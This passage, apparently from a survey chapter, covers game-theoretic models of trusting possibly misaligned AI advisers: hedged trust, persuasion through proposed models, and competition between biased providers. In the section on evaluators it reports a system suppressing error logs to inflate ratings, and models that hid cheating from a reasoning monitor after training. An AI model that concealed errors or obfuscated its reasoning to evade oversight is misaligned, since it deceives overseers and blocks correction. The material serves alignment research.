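In a more balanced group, the system has more ways to lie. When 40% need treatment, an attribute that marks 40% of patients lets it direct treatment to either side of the split, as in the opening example. If the attribute marks just under 20%, the system can't claim that half of the unmarked patients need treatment, because there are too many of them for that claim to pass the check. The best and worst cases are then about 0.2 and −0.2, which Fudenberg and Liang call the *hedge point*. Moving from there to full trust raises the best case by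 0.2 but lowers the worst case by 0.4.

Let α again be the probability that the system is aligned, and suppose the designer gives weight α to the best case and 1 − α to the worst. For the group with 30%, she should trust fully if α is above 1/2 and share nothing if it is below. For the group with 40%, she should trust fully only if α is above 2/3, and hedge if it is between 1/2 and 2/3.

| Patients who need treatment | Best and worst case at the hedge point | Best and worst case at the trust point | α above which full trust is best |
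|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | no hedge point | 0.30 and −0.30 | 1/2 |
| 35% | 0.30 and −0.30 | 0.35 and −0.65 | 7/8 |
| 40% | 0.20 and −0.20 | 0.40 and −0.60 | 2/3 |
| 45% | 0.10 and −0.10 | 0.45 and −0.55 | 9/16 |

Full trust is hardest to justify when the need is just above one third, because it then adds almost nothing to the best case but lets the system send the treatment to the larger side of the split.

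A hospital with several groups of patients should withdraw its trust in stages. In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, 65% of patients need treatment in one group and 52% in another. As α falls, the designer hedges first in the 65% group. Once α is below 7/8, she lets the system single out only 30% of the patients in that group. She hedges in the 52% group only when α is below about 0.52, because hedging there means letting the system single out only 4% of patients. When α is below one half, she shares nothing about any group.

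### Why rare attributes cap the harm

The designer cannot make the system use an attribute honestly, but she can limit how many patients it affects. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute marks 1% of them, a misaligned system can make her mistreat at most that 1%. If 30% need treatment and she will accept mistreating at most 10%, she can choose an attribute that marks one cluster of 10%, or several smaller clusters totaling 10%.

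The cap limits the benefit as much as the harm. A designer who only weighs the two cases by α therefore has no reason to choose a rare attribute in a low-risk group, because one end of the line is always at least as good. Rare attributes are useful to a designer who has a firm limit on acceptable harm or is dealing with a balanced group.

The best and worst cases also assume different things about the attribute, not only about the system's motives. When the attribute marks 10% of patients, the best case requires that all of them need treatment, and the worst case requires that none does. If all of them need it, a misaligned system can at most deny this, and if none does, an aligned system can only tell her so. Either way she is left at R_0. No single attribute of this kind can produce both the best and worst outcomes, so weighing them by α assumes that the attribute is favorable exactly when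 the system is aligned. The opening example avoids this problem because the same attribute led to both 0.4 and −0.6.

### Bounding what an attribute can reveal

So far, the need for treatment among the marked patients could be anything from 0 to 100%. Fudenberg and Liang next let the designer choose attributes for which she can put bounds on this need. If she treats nobody by default and the upper bound is below one half, no report within the bounds can persuade her to treat anyone, so the system can neither help nor hurt.

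A higher upper bound always benefits her, but a higher lower bound improves the worst case and reduces the best case. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and she knows that at least 10% of patients on each side of the split need it. Mistakes then do less damage, because even the worst group to treat includes some patients who need treatment. But an aligned system can no longer separate the patients perfectly. At the trust point, the attribute marks about 22% of patients, the best case falls from 0.30 to 0.22, and the worst case improves from −0.30 to −0.18.

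When at most a third of patients need treatment, her best choice is to leave the upper bound at 100% and raise the lower bound as her trust falls. The attribute can then be decisive evidence for treatment but never against it. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that irregular heartbeat might be such an attribute, because some patterns would point strongly to a particular heart procedure but none would rule it out.

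With 30% needing treatment and α = 1/2, the best lower bound is about 16%. The best and worst cases are then about 0.16 and −0.11, so she gains on balance, whereas without bounds she could only break even. With suitable bounds, she can use the system as long as α is above about 0.29, even if it is more likely to be misaligned than aligned. However, this requires her to know a good deal about how an attribute relates to the need for treatment before she asks the system about that relation.

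### When the sender supplies the interpretation

A receiver may have all the data and still depend on someone else to explain them. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study a sender who cannot change or hide the data but can propose a *model*, an account of how likely the data would be in each state. The receiver compares this model with her own default, adopts whichever makes the observed data more likely given her prior, and then updates by Bayes' rule.

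In the paper's leading example, an entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially thinks that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In fact, one rate applies to all the start-ups, so the investor should estimate a 4/7 (57%) chance that the next one will succeed. The entrepreneur's promoter claims that the rate changed after the second failure, so only the three successes count, which raises the estimate to 4/5 (80%). The investor finds this false account more convincing because the observed record has a probability of 8.3% under it, compared with only 1.7% under the true account.

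The promoter picked the break that suited him after seeing the record, and her test does not allow for that. The test would be reasonable if he had chosen the account beforehand. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also assume that she cannot think of new accounts herself and does not discount accounts from a biased sender. They report that their main results hold qualitatively when she is more sceptical of senders with misaligned incentives.

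Another of their examples can show how the receiver falls below R_0. One in five investment funds is good, and an investor wants to buy a fund only if it is more likely good than bad. Good funds had a 75% chance of high returns last year, and bad funds had a 25% chance. She knows this, so high returns raise her probability that the fund is good from 20% to 43%, and she still declines. She therefore never buys and is right 80% of the time, which is R_0.

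Now a broker tells her, whenever returns are high, that good funds always have high returns and bad funds have them only 20% of the time. She adopts this account because it makes high returns slightly more likely than the true account does (36% versus 35%). Her probability that the fund is good rises to 56%, and she buys. She is now right only when a good fund had high returns (15% of cases) or a bad fund had low returns (60%), so her accuracy drops to 75%.

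The earlier proof fails because her beliefs no longer average to the prior. She uses the broker's model after high returns and her own after low ones, so the average probability she assigns to a fund being good is about 24%, although only 20% of funds are good.

The test does limit what the broker can make her believe. Under any model, the posterior for a state is its prior, times the probability of the data in that state, divided by the overall probability of the data. The second factor is at most 1, and the divisor must be at least as large as under her default. So her posterior can never exceed

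prior / (probability of the data under her default model).

After high returns, the limit is 0.20/0.35, or 57%. After low returns, it is 0.20/0.65, or 31%, so the broker cannot sell her the fund. If only one fund in ten were good, the limit after high returns would be 33%, and the broker could not sell her the fund then either. But if she saw returns so high that they had a probability of 7% under her default, the limit would be above 100%, and the broker could convince her that the fund was certainly good.

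The receiver is therefore easiest to mislead when the data are surprising. A long record also makes her easier to mislead, because any particular long sequence is improbable. If the start-up investor were open to every possible account of the data, the promoter could raise her estimate to 99%. More data protect the receiver only if she will interpret them in only one way. In *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam simulate coin flips in which the sender can claim that only the most recent ones count. In the simulation, a longer record lets the sender push her estimate further above what the true model would give.

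The appendix also shows when the receiver is worse off than she would be without the sender, by splitting the sender's effect into two parts. The information part is what she would gain by switching from her default model to the true one, and it is never negative. The framing part is the further gain or loss from switching from the true model to the one the sender proposes, and it is never positive if the sender could have persuaded her of the truth. She is worse off when the loss from framing exceeds the gain from information. If her default model was already correct, as with the fund, the information part is zero, so the sender cannot make her better off and may harm her.

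A receiver who would otherwise ignore the data can gain from a sender, because her payoff without one is only R_0. But she may also accept any account the sender gives. In the one-fact example, a sender could tell her that whatever she has observed proves the claim. She would then always guess "yes" and be right 30% of the time instead of 70%.

*Causal Persuasion* (2026) applies a similar idea to claims about cause and effect. The sender chooses which variables to disclose and proposes an account of what causes what. A naive receiver accepts any account consistent with the data on those variables. As with the false medical report, this is a weak test because the sender decides what the data cover. For example, a naive receiver who learns only that people who take a supplement are healthier will accept that the supplement improves health, although healthier people may be more likely to take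 supplements. A sophisticated receiver accepts the claim only if the data rule out every alternative.

### A bias that leaves the floor in place

Some mistakes are much less dangerous. The receiver whom Pan and colleagues study knows the scheme but gives the evidence too little weight, and she still never falls below R_0. If λ is a number between 0 and 1, she acts on the belief

λ × (correct posterior) + (1 − λ) × (prior).

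The floor holds for every λ because she leaves her default action only when the correct posterior also favours the switch. Expected payoffs are linear in beliefs and no action beats her default at the prior, so every switch is worth at least 1/λ times what she thinks it is worth. For example, if she gives the evidence half its proper weight, she gains at least twice as much as she expects.

The receiver's bias can even protect her. In the one-fact example, a receiver with λ = 1/2 guesses "yes" only if the correct posterior is at least 0.7. A sender who knows this has to provide better evidence, so the receiver is right 87% of the time, compared with 70% if she updated perfectly. At λ = 2/7, only proof will persuade her, so the sender reveals everything. At any lower λ, nothing can persuade her, and she is again right 70% of the time. The bias works like a stricter standard of proof, except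 that she is never tempted to relax it. Similarly, *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) finds that a customer who is biased against a product when processing information about it may fare better on average than an unbiased one.

The sender may first have to learn how biased the receiver is. Pan and colleagues design a method for a sender who deals with the same receiver many times and sees only what she does. The sender loses little if its evidence is slightly stronger than she requires, but it loses her "yes" altogether if the evidence is slightly too weak. It therefore starts with evidence strong enough to convince her and weakens it toward her threshold in ever smaller steps. Over T rounds, its total loss from not knowing her bias, λ, grows only in proportion to log log T, which barely increases. Averaged over all her decisions, any extra information she gets while the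 sender is learning soon becomes negligible.

The floor still holds under this bias, but more information is no longer always better for the receiver. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* gives an example of an investment that gains 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other, with both states equally likely. Investing is worthwhile only if the good state is at least 60% likely. Suppose λ is 1/2. If a signal produces correct posteriors of 0 or 75%, the receiver invests after the favourable result and earns 5 on average. A finer signal splits the 75% into 62.5% and 87.5%. When the correct posterior is 62.5%, she believes the probability is only about 56%, so she misses a worthwhile investment and her average falls to about 4.6. An aligned adviser should therefore give her the coarser signal.

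For any receiver who overreacts, however, there are decision problems in which information makes her worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. In the earlier one-fact example, overreaction took the receiver below R_0.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Developers train many AI systems on human feedback. People rate or compare a system's work, and training makes the system more likely to do whatever earned high ratings. The evaluator is the receiver. If she sees only part of the work, she has to guess the rest, and training rewards the system for how good its work seems to her.

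In 2024, Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. On average,

estimated value = true value + overestimates − underestimates.

Training that selects a system for its estimated value may select one with a lower true value than the best possible system but an estimated value at least as high. If so, the selected system must cause larger overestimates than the best one, smaller underestimates, or both. Lang and colleagues call larger overestimates *deceptive inflation* and smaller underestimates *overjustification*.

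Suppose a system installs software and the evaluator sees only its log. An honest system succeeds half the time and leaves its error messages in the log, so she correctly rates it at 50% on average. Another system suppresses the messages. It succeeds only 40% of the time, because nobody notices and fixes the faults, but she takes a clean log to mean a 90% chance of success. Training favours the second system, whose behaviour is a case of deceptive inflation.

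Overjustification makes a system less useful without giving the evaluator a false impression. A system that works quietly might succeed 90% of the time but be rated only 0.6 because the evaluator sees no explanation. A system that stops to document every step might succeed 80% of the time and be rated 0.8. Training selects the second system because its rating is higher, even though the documentation lowers its success rate.

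The evaluator in the first case goes wrong because she assumes the system leaves errors in the log. If she knew that it always suppressed them, she would learn nothing from a clean log and would rate it at 0.4. Developers could try to correct for what she can and cannot see. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes lets them recover the true objective, but in other cases different objectives would produce exactly the same feedback. For example, if she can never tell two outcomes apart, developers may be able to learn from her ratings only the average of the values she places on them.

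Lang and Forré took up this approach in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They propose interpreting an evaluator's feedback using a model of what she believes the system did, and suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might provide this model. The proposal is preliminary, and if the model of her beliefs is wrong, her feedback could be misinterpreted in new ways.

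Another option is to show the evaluator more of the work, but training can undermine this. Baker and colleagues (2025), whom Fudenberg and Liang cite, used one AI model to read another's written reasoning and look for attempts to cheat on its tasks. The monitor caught cheating that was hard to detect from the actions alone. But when the researchers also penalised the reasoning it flagged, heavy training produced models that still cheated but no longer revealed their intention in their written reasoning.

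## Several misaligned senders in competition

A person who distrusts one AI system can ask another. In the bit-guessing model of Yachbes and Tardos, a lone committed sender that wants "yes" on every fact and uses its best scheme takes the receiver at most halfway from R_0 to full information, and may leave her at R_0. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that several senders can give her nearly everything an aligned sender would, even if each alone would be useless to her. This requires that their biases roughly cancel out and that each sender responds to what the others do.

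### When the biases cancel

Collina and colleagues give the example of doctors who consult AI systems that drug companies have built or sponsored. Suppose a doctor must prescribe drug A or drug B. Drug A is right for 30% of patients and drug B for the rest. The doctor earns 1 for each correct prescription. Company A makes drug A, company B makes drug B, and each offers an AI system that can identify the right drug for each patient. A company earns 1 when the patient gets the right drug, plus a bonus of 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its own product.

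Either system alone would be useless to the doctor. Even when drug A is the wrong one, Company A prefers that she prescribe it, because the company then earns 2 instead of 1. It therefore behaves like the sender in the one-fact example. She prescribes drug A 60% of the time and is right 70% of the time. She prescribes drug B by default, so Company B has no reason to tell her anything, and she is again right 70% of the time.

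But exactly one company collects the bonus on each prescription. The average of the two companies' payoffs is therefore always the doctor's payoff plus 1, so anything that raises this average also raises her payoff.

The general condition covers any number of providers. Write U_i(a, y) for provider i's payoff and u(a, y) for the user's when she takes action a in state y. There must be weights w_i, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

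|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In the doctor's case, weights of one half and c = −1 make ε zero. The bonuses don't have to be equal. If company A's bonus were 10 and company B's were 2, weights of 1/6 and 5/6 would still make them cancel. The user never needs to know the weights.

If there were a third drug whose maker had no AI system, nothing would offset the bias against it. With bonuses of 0.4, the equal-weight average would be the doctor's payoff plus 0.2 when she prescribes drug A or B, and just her payoff when she prescribes the third. Subtracting 0.1 brings the average as close to her payoff as it can get, so ε is 0.1.

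Biases may also cancel because developers make different mistakes. Suppose every developer aims at the user's own objective and misses it by independent random errors that average to zero. Collina and colleagues show that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, m actions and n states, the equal-weight average comes within ε of her objective with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of systems exceeds

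ln(2mn/δ) / (2ε²).

With ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 415 systems, far more than the number of companies that train leading models. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case. But developers who train on similar data are unlikely to make independent errors.

### The main theorem

Each provider commits to a *conversation rule*, which fixes how its system replies at every point in a conversation. The providers choose their rules at the same time and have the same information. The user sees the rules, questions each system in private, and then takes the action that looks best to her. She may also have information of her own. In equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing only its own rule, given how the user would respond.

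Let W be the aligned-sender utility and R the user's expected payoff in some equilibrium. The theorem says that, in every equilibrium,

R ≥ W − 2ε.

To prove it, suppose that provider i alone switched to the rule an aligned sender would use. The user could ignore everyone else, so she would get at least W. Since the providers are in equilibrium, provider i cannot gain from the switch, and its expected payoffs satisfy

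U_i(after the switch) ≤ U_i(equilibrium).

The same is true of every provider. Multiplying each inequality by w_i and adding them up gives

Σ w_i U_i(after the switch) ≤ Σ w_i U_i(equilibrium).

The averaging condition implies that the left-hand side is at least W − c − ε and the right-hand side is at most R − c + ε. The constant c cancels, so R ≥ W − 2ε.

The doctor's example shows who makes the switch.

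| What the doctor learns | How often she is right | Company A's payoff | Company B's payoff | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| What company A alone would tell her | 70% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Which drug is right | 100% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

If both companies stay silent, company A can gain 0.9 by revealing which drug is right. If company A uses its favourite scheme and company B stays silent, company B can gain 0.9 by revealing which drug is right. In both cases the other company loses 0.3 and can't prevent it, because adding information won't make the doctor forget what she has learnt. Whenever the doctor gets less than 1, the average is below 2, so at least one company would gain by revealing everything.

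If both companies reveal everything, neither can change her decision by acting alone, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. The theorem shows that every other equilibrium is just as good for her.

The adding-up step also assumes that the outcome after the switch is the same whichever provider makes it. Otherwise the left-hand side would mix payoffs from different outcomes, and the averaging condition would not constrain their sum. The assumption holds if an aligned sender could tell the user her best action given everything that she and the providers know, because once she knows that action, she takes it regardless of who told her.

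It can fail when communication is limited. Suppose there are three drugs and each system can only answer "yes" or "no". An aligned system might say whether the most common drug is right. If it says "no", the doctor's choice between the other two would depend on what the other company's system said, so it could matter which company had switched.

The bound can also be much too low. In the case with a third drug and bonuses of 0.4, it guarantees the doctor only 0.8. But each company earns at least 1 when she prescribes the right drug and only 0.4 when she wrongly prescribes its own, so either would reveal everything even without a rival.

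### Consulting several advisers without competition

Consulting several systems with opposite biases and combining their answers can fail, as Collina and colleagues show with a courtroom example.

A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor earns 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and nothing for an acquittal. The defence attorney earns 2 for acquitting an innocent defendant, 1 for acquitting a guilty one and nothing for a conviction. The judge's payoff always equals the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs, so their biases cancel exactly.

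Now suppose each lawyer plans the evidence as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor offers nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence attorney designs evidence that favours acquittal for every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones. When the evidence favours acquittal, the judge considers guilt and innocence equally likely, and she acquits because she breaks ties that way. Her expected payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 if she knew the truth. She would also get 5/3 by ignoring both lawyers and always convicting, so the share recovered is zero.

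The prosecutor made a mistake by ignoring the defence. He expects 2/3 under this arrangement, because only half the guilty defendants are convicted, but he could get 4/3 by proving the truth in every case. The guarantee depends on someone noticing and taking such opportunities, so users would not have it if AI developers designed their systems without regard to their rivals' systems.

### Picking one provider after a trial

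A hospital may test several AI systems and then sign a contract with only one. Collina and colleagues model this by letting the user compare the rules the senders have committed to, choose the one that gives her the highest expected payoff, and ignore the rest. They prove the same bound, W − 2ε, for every equilibrium.

This version does not assume that an aligned sender could tell the decision-maker the best action. If she were getting less than W − 2ε, she would choose any provider that switched to the aligned sender's rule. She would then deal with that rule alone, so the outcome would be the same whichever provider had switched.

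In the doctor's example, the companies compete by offering more accurate systems. Suppose company A offers a system that makes her right 90% of the time and errs only towards drug A. Company B, whose expected payoff under that system is 2.1, can offer one that makes her right 91% of the time and errs only towards drug B. She switches, and company B's expected payoff rises to 2.49. Company A then has reason to offer a still more accurate system, and this continues until one of them reveals everything.

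The model assumes that the user can measure what each rule would be worth to her, which is hard to do in a trial period. It also assumes that providers care about what she decides even if a rival helps her decide, and that they gain nothing from simply being chosen. Real companies earn subscription fees, which give them a reason to win the contract even if they dislike the decisions that follow. The averaging condition does not account for these fees.

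### A user who chooses with some randomness

Collina and colleagues also consider a user who follows a simple routine. In each round she honestly reports how good each action looks to her, and at the end she picks each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated payoff). When λ is large, she nearly always picks the action that looks best.

The theorem is more robust if the user chooses her action with some randomness. A user who always takes the best-looking action may change her decision completely because of a tiny difference in what two providers tell her. If she randomises, tiny differences in her estimates change her behaviour only slightly. It then matters little which provider switches, even if an aligned sender could only teach her the approximate value of each action.

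If outcomes after a switch differ by at most d depending on who makes it, the decision-maker's guarantee falls by a further d. When her estimates are accurate to within e_u, d is at most exp(4λe_u) − 1. The randomness in her choices lowers her payoff by up to ln(m)/λ, where m is the number of actions. She therefore wants λ large enough to keep her own mistakes rare, but a larger λ makes her more sensitive to errors in her estimates.

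Collina and colleagues show that honest conversation produces accurate estimates by assuming that the decision-maker's information and the providers' are substitutes, meaning that hers is worth less to her once she has theirs. The resulting guarantee can in principle come close to her full-information utility, but the proof requires an extremely long conversation. With ten actions and λ = 50, randomising lowers her utility by at most 0.046. To keep d below 0.05, her estimates must be accurate to about 0.00024, and the proof ensures this only after more than 10^31 rounds, even allowing a 1% chance of failure. Real conversations may converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

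### What the experiments test

To test whether the biases of real AI systems cancel, Collina and colleagues checked how well a weighted combination of the systems' judgements could match a target that no single system matched.

In one experiment, the researchers told the language model gpt-4.1-mini to answer as an ordinary person with common sense, and its ratings of 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements, were the target. Another model then rephrased this instruction in 100 ways, and the researchers collected ratings under each version. In a second experiment, the target was the average human rating of films in the MovieLens dataset, and the AI ratings came from 100 versions of a prompt about an average viewer. The researchers fitted the weights on four fifths of the items and measured the error on the rest.

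| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared error, compared with the best single version | about 52% | about 75% |
| The same, with weights that must add up to 1 | about 52% | about 71% |
| Versions given any weight, out of 100 | about 18 | about 26 |

The squared-error reductions in the first row correspond to drops of about 31% and 50% in typical error. Results were similar with more varied instructions, such as rating scenarios as a utilitarian or films as a fan of romances.

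A simple average of the versions did badly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single version. This is evidence against the idea that developers' errors are independent and average to zero, because equal weights would then have worked well. The versions seem to share some errors, which only carefully chosen weights could correct.

For the third experiment, Collina and colleagues used OpinionQA, which contains answers to Pew Research survey questions from Americans and from nine language models. For each of several surveys, they tried to match the answers of 50 randomly chosen people. The best non-negative combination of models was consistently closer to a person's answers than the best single model, and the fit generally improved as they added models.

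These results measure average error, but ε in the theorem is the largest error for any action in any state. A combination could have a small average error and still be far off on the question that matters. The same model also produced both the ETHICS target and the ratings used to match it, which probably made the task easier than matching a person would be. None of the three experiments involved systems that were trying to influence anyone.

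A fourth experiment simulated the game in which the user picks one provider. The researchers used three small payoff tables, each with five or six providers. They let the providers take turns improving their offers, and also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user. Her payoff was usually above the bound, sometimes equal to it, and never below it. In most cases, moving from one provider to two raised her payoff significantly.

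The simulation is more useful for showing how often the decision-maker does better than the bound than for testing the bound, which is already proved. However, the choice of film makes little difference in the MovieLens table. If all six genres are equally likely, a viewer who always saw the worst film on offer would lose only about 0.08 compared with one who always saw the best.

### A small chance that a rival is unbiased

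Competition can help the receiver even when the senders usually have the same bias. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) study a policymaker deciding whether to implement a policy that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each of two experts is unbiased with a small probability q and otherwise always wants the policy implemented. The experts commit to rules for what they will report before they learn the facts or their own preferences, and the policymaker then chooses one expert to hear.

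With one expert, the policymaker is right with probability 0.5 + q/2, because a biased expert recommends the policy whatever its effects. With two experts, she is always right in every equilibrium, however small q is.

Each expert can slightly improve on the other's offer. Expert 2 can copy expert 1's rule and add a promise to report harm in some cases where expert 2 turns out to be unbiased. The policymaker prefers the new rule because she learns more from it. Expert 2 prefers it too, because the extra honesty applies only when its interests match the policymaker's. Expert 1 could not have included this promise in its own rule, because it doesn't know expert 2's preferences. If one expert offers a rule that hides something, the other can therefore offer one that the policymaker prefers.

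Gradwohl and colleagues prove this for a wide range of preferences. Their main requirement is that, whatever one sender knows, there is some chance that each other sender wants the same action as the receiver. The averaging condition of Collina and colleagues requires the senders' biases to offset each other, but no sender ever has to be aligned with the receiver.

The policymaker does better by hearing one expert than by hearing both, because experts don't have to compete to be heard if she hears both. In that case, there is an equilibrium in which biased experts always recommend the policy and unbiased ones tell the truth. With q = 0.1, she is then right 59.5% of the time, compared with 100% if she commits to hearing only one.

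The result fails at q = 0. Both experts can then recommend the policy every time, and the policymaker is right only half the time. The guarantee jumps from 50% to 100% when q rises from zero to one in a million, so it relies on experts responding to very small advantages. They also have a strong motive not to respond, because with q = 0.01 each expert gets its way about 99% of the time if both stick to the uninformative rules, but only 50.5% of the time in equilibrium.

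### Many users and personalised systems

The theorems so far concern one user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers users with different aims, each of whom picks one provider. It compares systems that can treat each user differently with systems that must follow the same rule for everyone.

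The providers may also have different information, which lowers the benchmark. The proof relies on several providers being able to make the same switch, so it can use only rules that all of them could carry out. The user's benchmark is therefore what an aligned sender could give her using only what every provider knows. If one provider knows the first three of five independent facts and another knows the last three, the benchmark counts only the third fact, so the user may be guaranteed very little even though the providers together know all five.

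If rules are personalised and a version of the averaging condition holds, each user gets close to this benchmark in every equilibrium. Each provider's payoff must be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and a weighted combination of the parts that concern a given user must come close to her own payoff. A provider can then make one user a better offer without changing what it tells anyone else. Only some providers have to meet the condition, and adding others does not weaken the guarantee.

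A rule that applies to everyone can undo this. Suppose there are ten equally likely states, and each of two users earns 0.9 for naming the true state and 0.1 for abstaining. A blind guess earns 0.09 on average, so an uninformed user abstains. Provider 1 earns 1/3 if user 1 is right and 2/3 if user 2 abstains. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users reversed.

If both providers say nothing, each earns 2/3. If either reveals the state, both users hear it and that provider earns only 1/3. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and each user gets 0.1 when she could have had 0.9. With personalised rules, provider 1 would inform user 1 and provider 2 would inform user 2, giving each user 0.9 and each provider 1/3.

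The guarantee still holds under a common rule if each provider's payoff is close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs and the providers can reveal everything they know. Even then, adding a user can lower an existing user's payoff. In one example, a provider reveals everything to a single user, who earns 1 for a right answer and 2/3 for abstaining. A second user then arrives with the same preferences, but the provider wants this one to abstain. Since it can't inform one without informing the other, it reveals nothing, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. With personalised rules, she would have kept her original guarantee.

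An experiment on OpinionQA tested the stronger condition, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The bound multiplies the fitting error by a factor that is large when every provider gives little weight to some group. With a single model, this factor was about 7 for the best model and more than 10,000 for the worst. Adding one or two more models reduced it by orders of magnitude.

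Personalisation also has a drawback when there is no competition, because a lone sender can use private messages to exploit each receiver individually.

### Shared biases and collusion

Competition does little to correct a bias that all the providers share. Suppose both companies in the doctor's example earned their bonus of 2 from drug A. One could use its best scheme while the other stayed silent. Both would get 1.9, the most that any scheme could give them, so neither would have reason to change. The doctor would be right 70% of the time, the same as without any adviser. This is consistent with the theorem, because a shared bias makes ε large, and here 2ε exceeds the most she could earn.

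If the biases cancel, collusion that makes every provider better off can lower the user's payoff by at most 2ε. Such collusion must raise the weighted average of the providers' payoffs, and that average follows the user's payoff to within ε.

Side payments remove this protection. In the earlier case, where company A's bonus is 10 and company B's is 2, the doctor learns which drug is right in equilibrium, company A gets 4 and company B gets 2.4. If company B stays silent while company A uses its favourite scheme, company A gets 6.7 and company B gets 1.5. Company A could therefore pay company B anything between 0.9 and 2.7 for its silence. Both companies would gain, but the doctor would again choose the right drug only 70% of the time. A merger between the two companies would have the same effect.

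### Whether providers would reach equilibrium

The theorem applies to providers that are already in equilibrium, but an equilibrium may be hard to find. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, prove that even with two senders, computing one sender's best reply to the other is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP. Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general if the receiver is sometimes indifferent between actions.

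The bound holds even if providers haven't found their best replies, as long as none of them would gain by switching to the aligned sender's rule. This is the only change the proof considers, and the rule is easy to find when providers can reveal everything they know. If each provider would pass up a gain of up to g from switching, the user still gets at least W − 2ε − g.

A provider that only makes small adjustments might never consider such a large change. Hossain and colleagues used neural networks to search 1,250 randomly generated games for arrangements in which no sender could do better by making a small change. These arrangements typically gave the senders more than full disclosure would. The payoffs were random, so the senders' biases may not have cancelled out. Still, developers who adjust their systems step by step could get stuck at similar arrangements.

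### Users who cannot see the rules

A provider gains from becoming more honest only if users notice. Suppose two drug companies each recommend their own drug to every patient, so the doctor ignores them both. If company A starts telling the truth without her realising, her prescriptions stay the same and company A gains nothing. The uninformative arrangement is then stable, even though the companies' biases cancel exactly.

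Commitment matters for the same reason. Gradwohl and colleagues describe a regulator who can consult one of two lobbyists about electronic cigarettes. If the lobbyists commit to their rules, she always makes the right decision, and each lobbyist gets the decision they want 40% of the time. If they are free to say anything, they may tell her nothing useful, in which case she is right half the time and each lobbyist gets the decision they want 50% of the time. Collina and colleagues argue that a deployed model with fixed weights is a reasonable approximation to a commitment, but they expect this to become less true as AI agents change more over time.

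In the theorems, the user chooses a system by how good her decisions turn out to be. Real users may instead choose by how convincing or agreeable a system sounds, which gives providers a reason to compete on that. *Moloch's Bargain* (El, 2025) reports that market pressure can systematically erode alignment when language models compete for audiences.

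## Experiments with people and language models

The R_0 guarantee assumes that the receiver knows the sender's scheme, has a correct prior and updates by Bayes' rule. Experimenters can meet the first two conditions by explaining the whole game to her. Whether she benefits then depends on how well she updates. Outside the laboratory, she may not know that her adviser has a goal of its own.

### A guessing game with human senders

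In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested how commitment and a ban on false messages affect what senders tell receivers. A computer draws one ball from an urn holding two blue balls and one red one. The receiver earns $2 if she guesses its colour, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Without information from the sender, the receiver should always guess blue, which is right two thirds of the time and earns her $1.33 a round on average.

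The sender first announces a rule that sets the probability of each message for each ball colour, and the receiver sees it. The sender then learns the ball's colour and can privately change the rule. Both players know the probability that the announced rule determines the message, which is 20%, 80% or 100%. At 100% the sender is fully committed, so there is no second step. In half the sessions, senders can send any message. In the other half, they cannot call a blue ball red or a red ball blue, but they can send a blank message.

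Fréchette and colleagues recruited 384 New York University students, who each played 25 rounds with changing partners and earned about $37 on average. The results come from the last ten rounds, when the players had some experience.

The researchers measured communication by the correlation φ between the ball's colour and the receiver's guess. A correlation is not a payoff. In theory, a fully committed sender produces a correlation of 0.5 under either rule, yet the receiver is still right only 67% of the time. If she guesses red a fraction g of the time, her accuracy is

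2/3 − g/3 + 0.94 × φ × √(g(1 − g)).

The table's last column applies this formula to the correlations that Fréchette and colleagues observed, for every g that could raise her above R_0.

| Messages allowed | Chance that the announced rule applies | Predicted accuracy | Observed correlation | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 80% | 67% | 0.19 | 69% at best |
| Any | 100% | 67% | 0.22 | 70% at best |
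| True or blank | 80% | 73% | 0.78 | 88–90% |
| True or blank | 100% | 67% | 0.68 | 81–86% |

These figures are rough because they are calculated as if every pair of players had the average correlation. If a few very informative senders account for most of the correlation, the first two figures could be a few points too low.

Receivers clearly did better than R_0 when senders were banned from sending false messages. With full commitment, they gained about half of what full information would have added, although the theory predicts that they would gain nothing. When senders could send any message, receivers may have gained nothing or even lost a little. At a correlation of 0.22, a receiver beats R_0 only if she guesses red less than 28% of the time. If she guesses red a third of the time, she is right in about 65% of rounds.

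### Why true messages helped so much

Most of the unpredicted gain came from senders who failed to exploit their position. In the sessions where the announced rule applied 80% of the time, about a third of the strategies had senders acting as if the announcement did not bind them, which Fréchette and colleagues call *commitment blindness*. Under the ban on false messages, these senders reported every red ball and left the message blank for blue ones, so the receiver could always work out the colour. When any message was allowed, they said "red" whatever the colour, and the receiver learned nothing from it.

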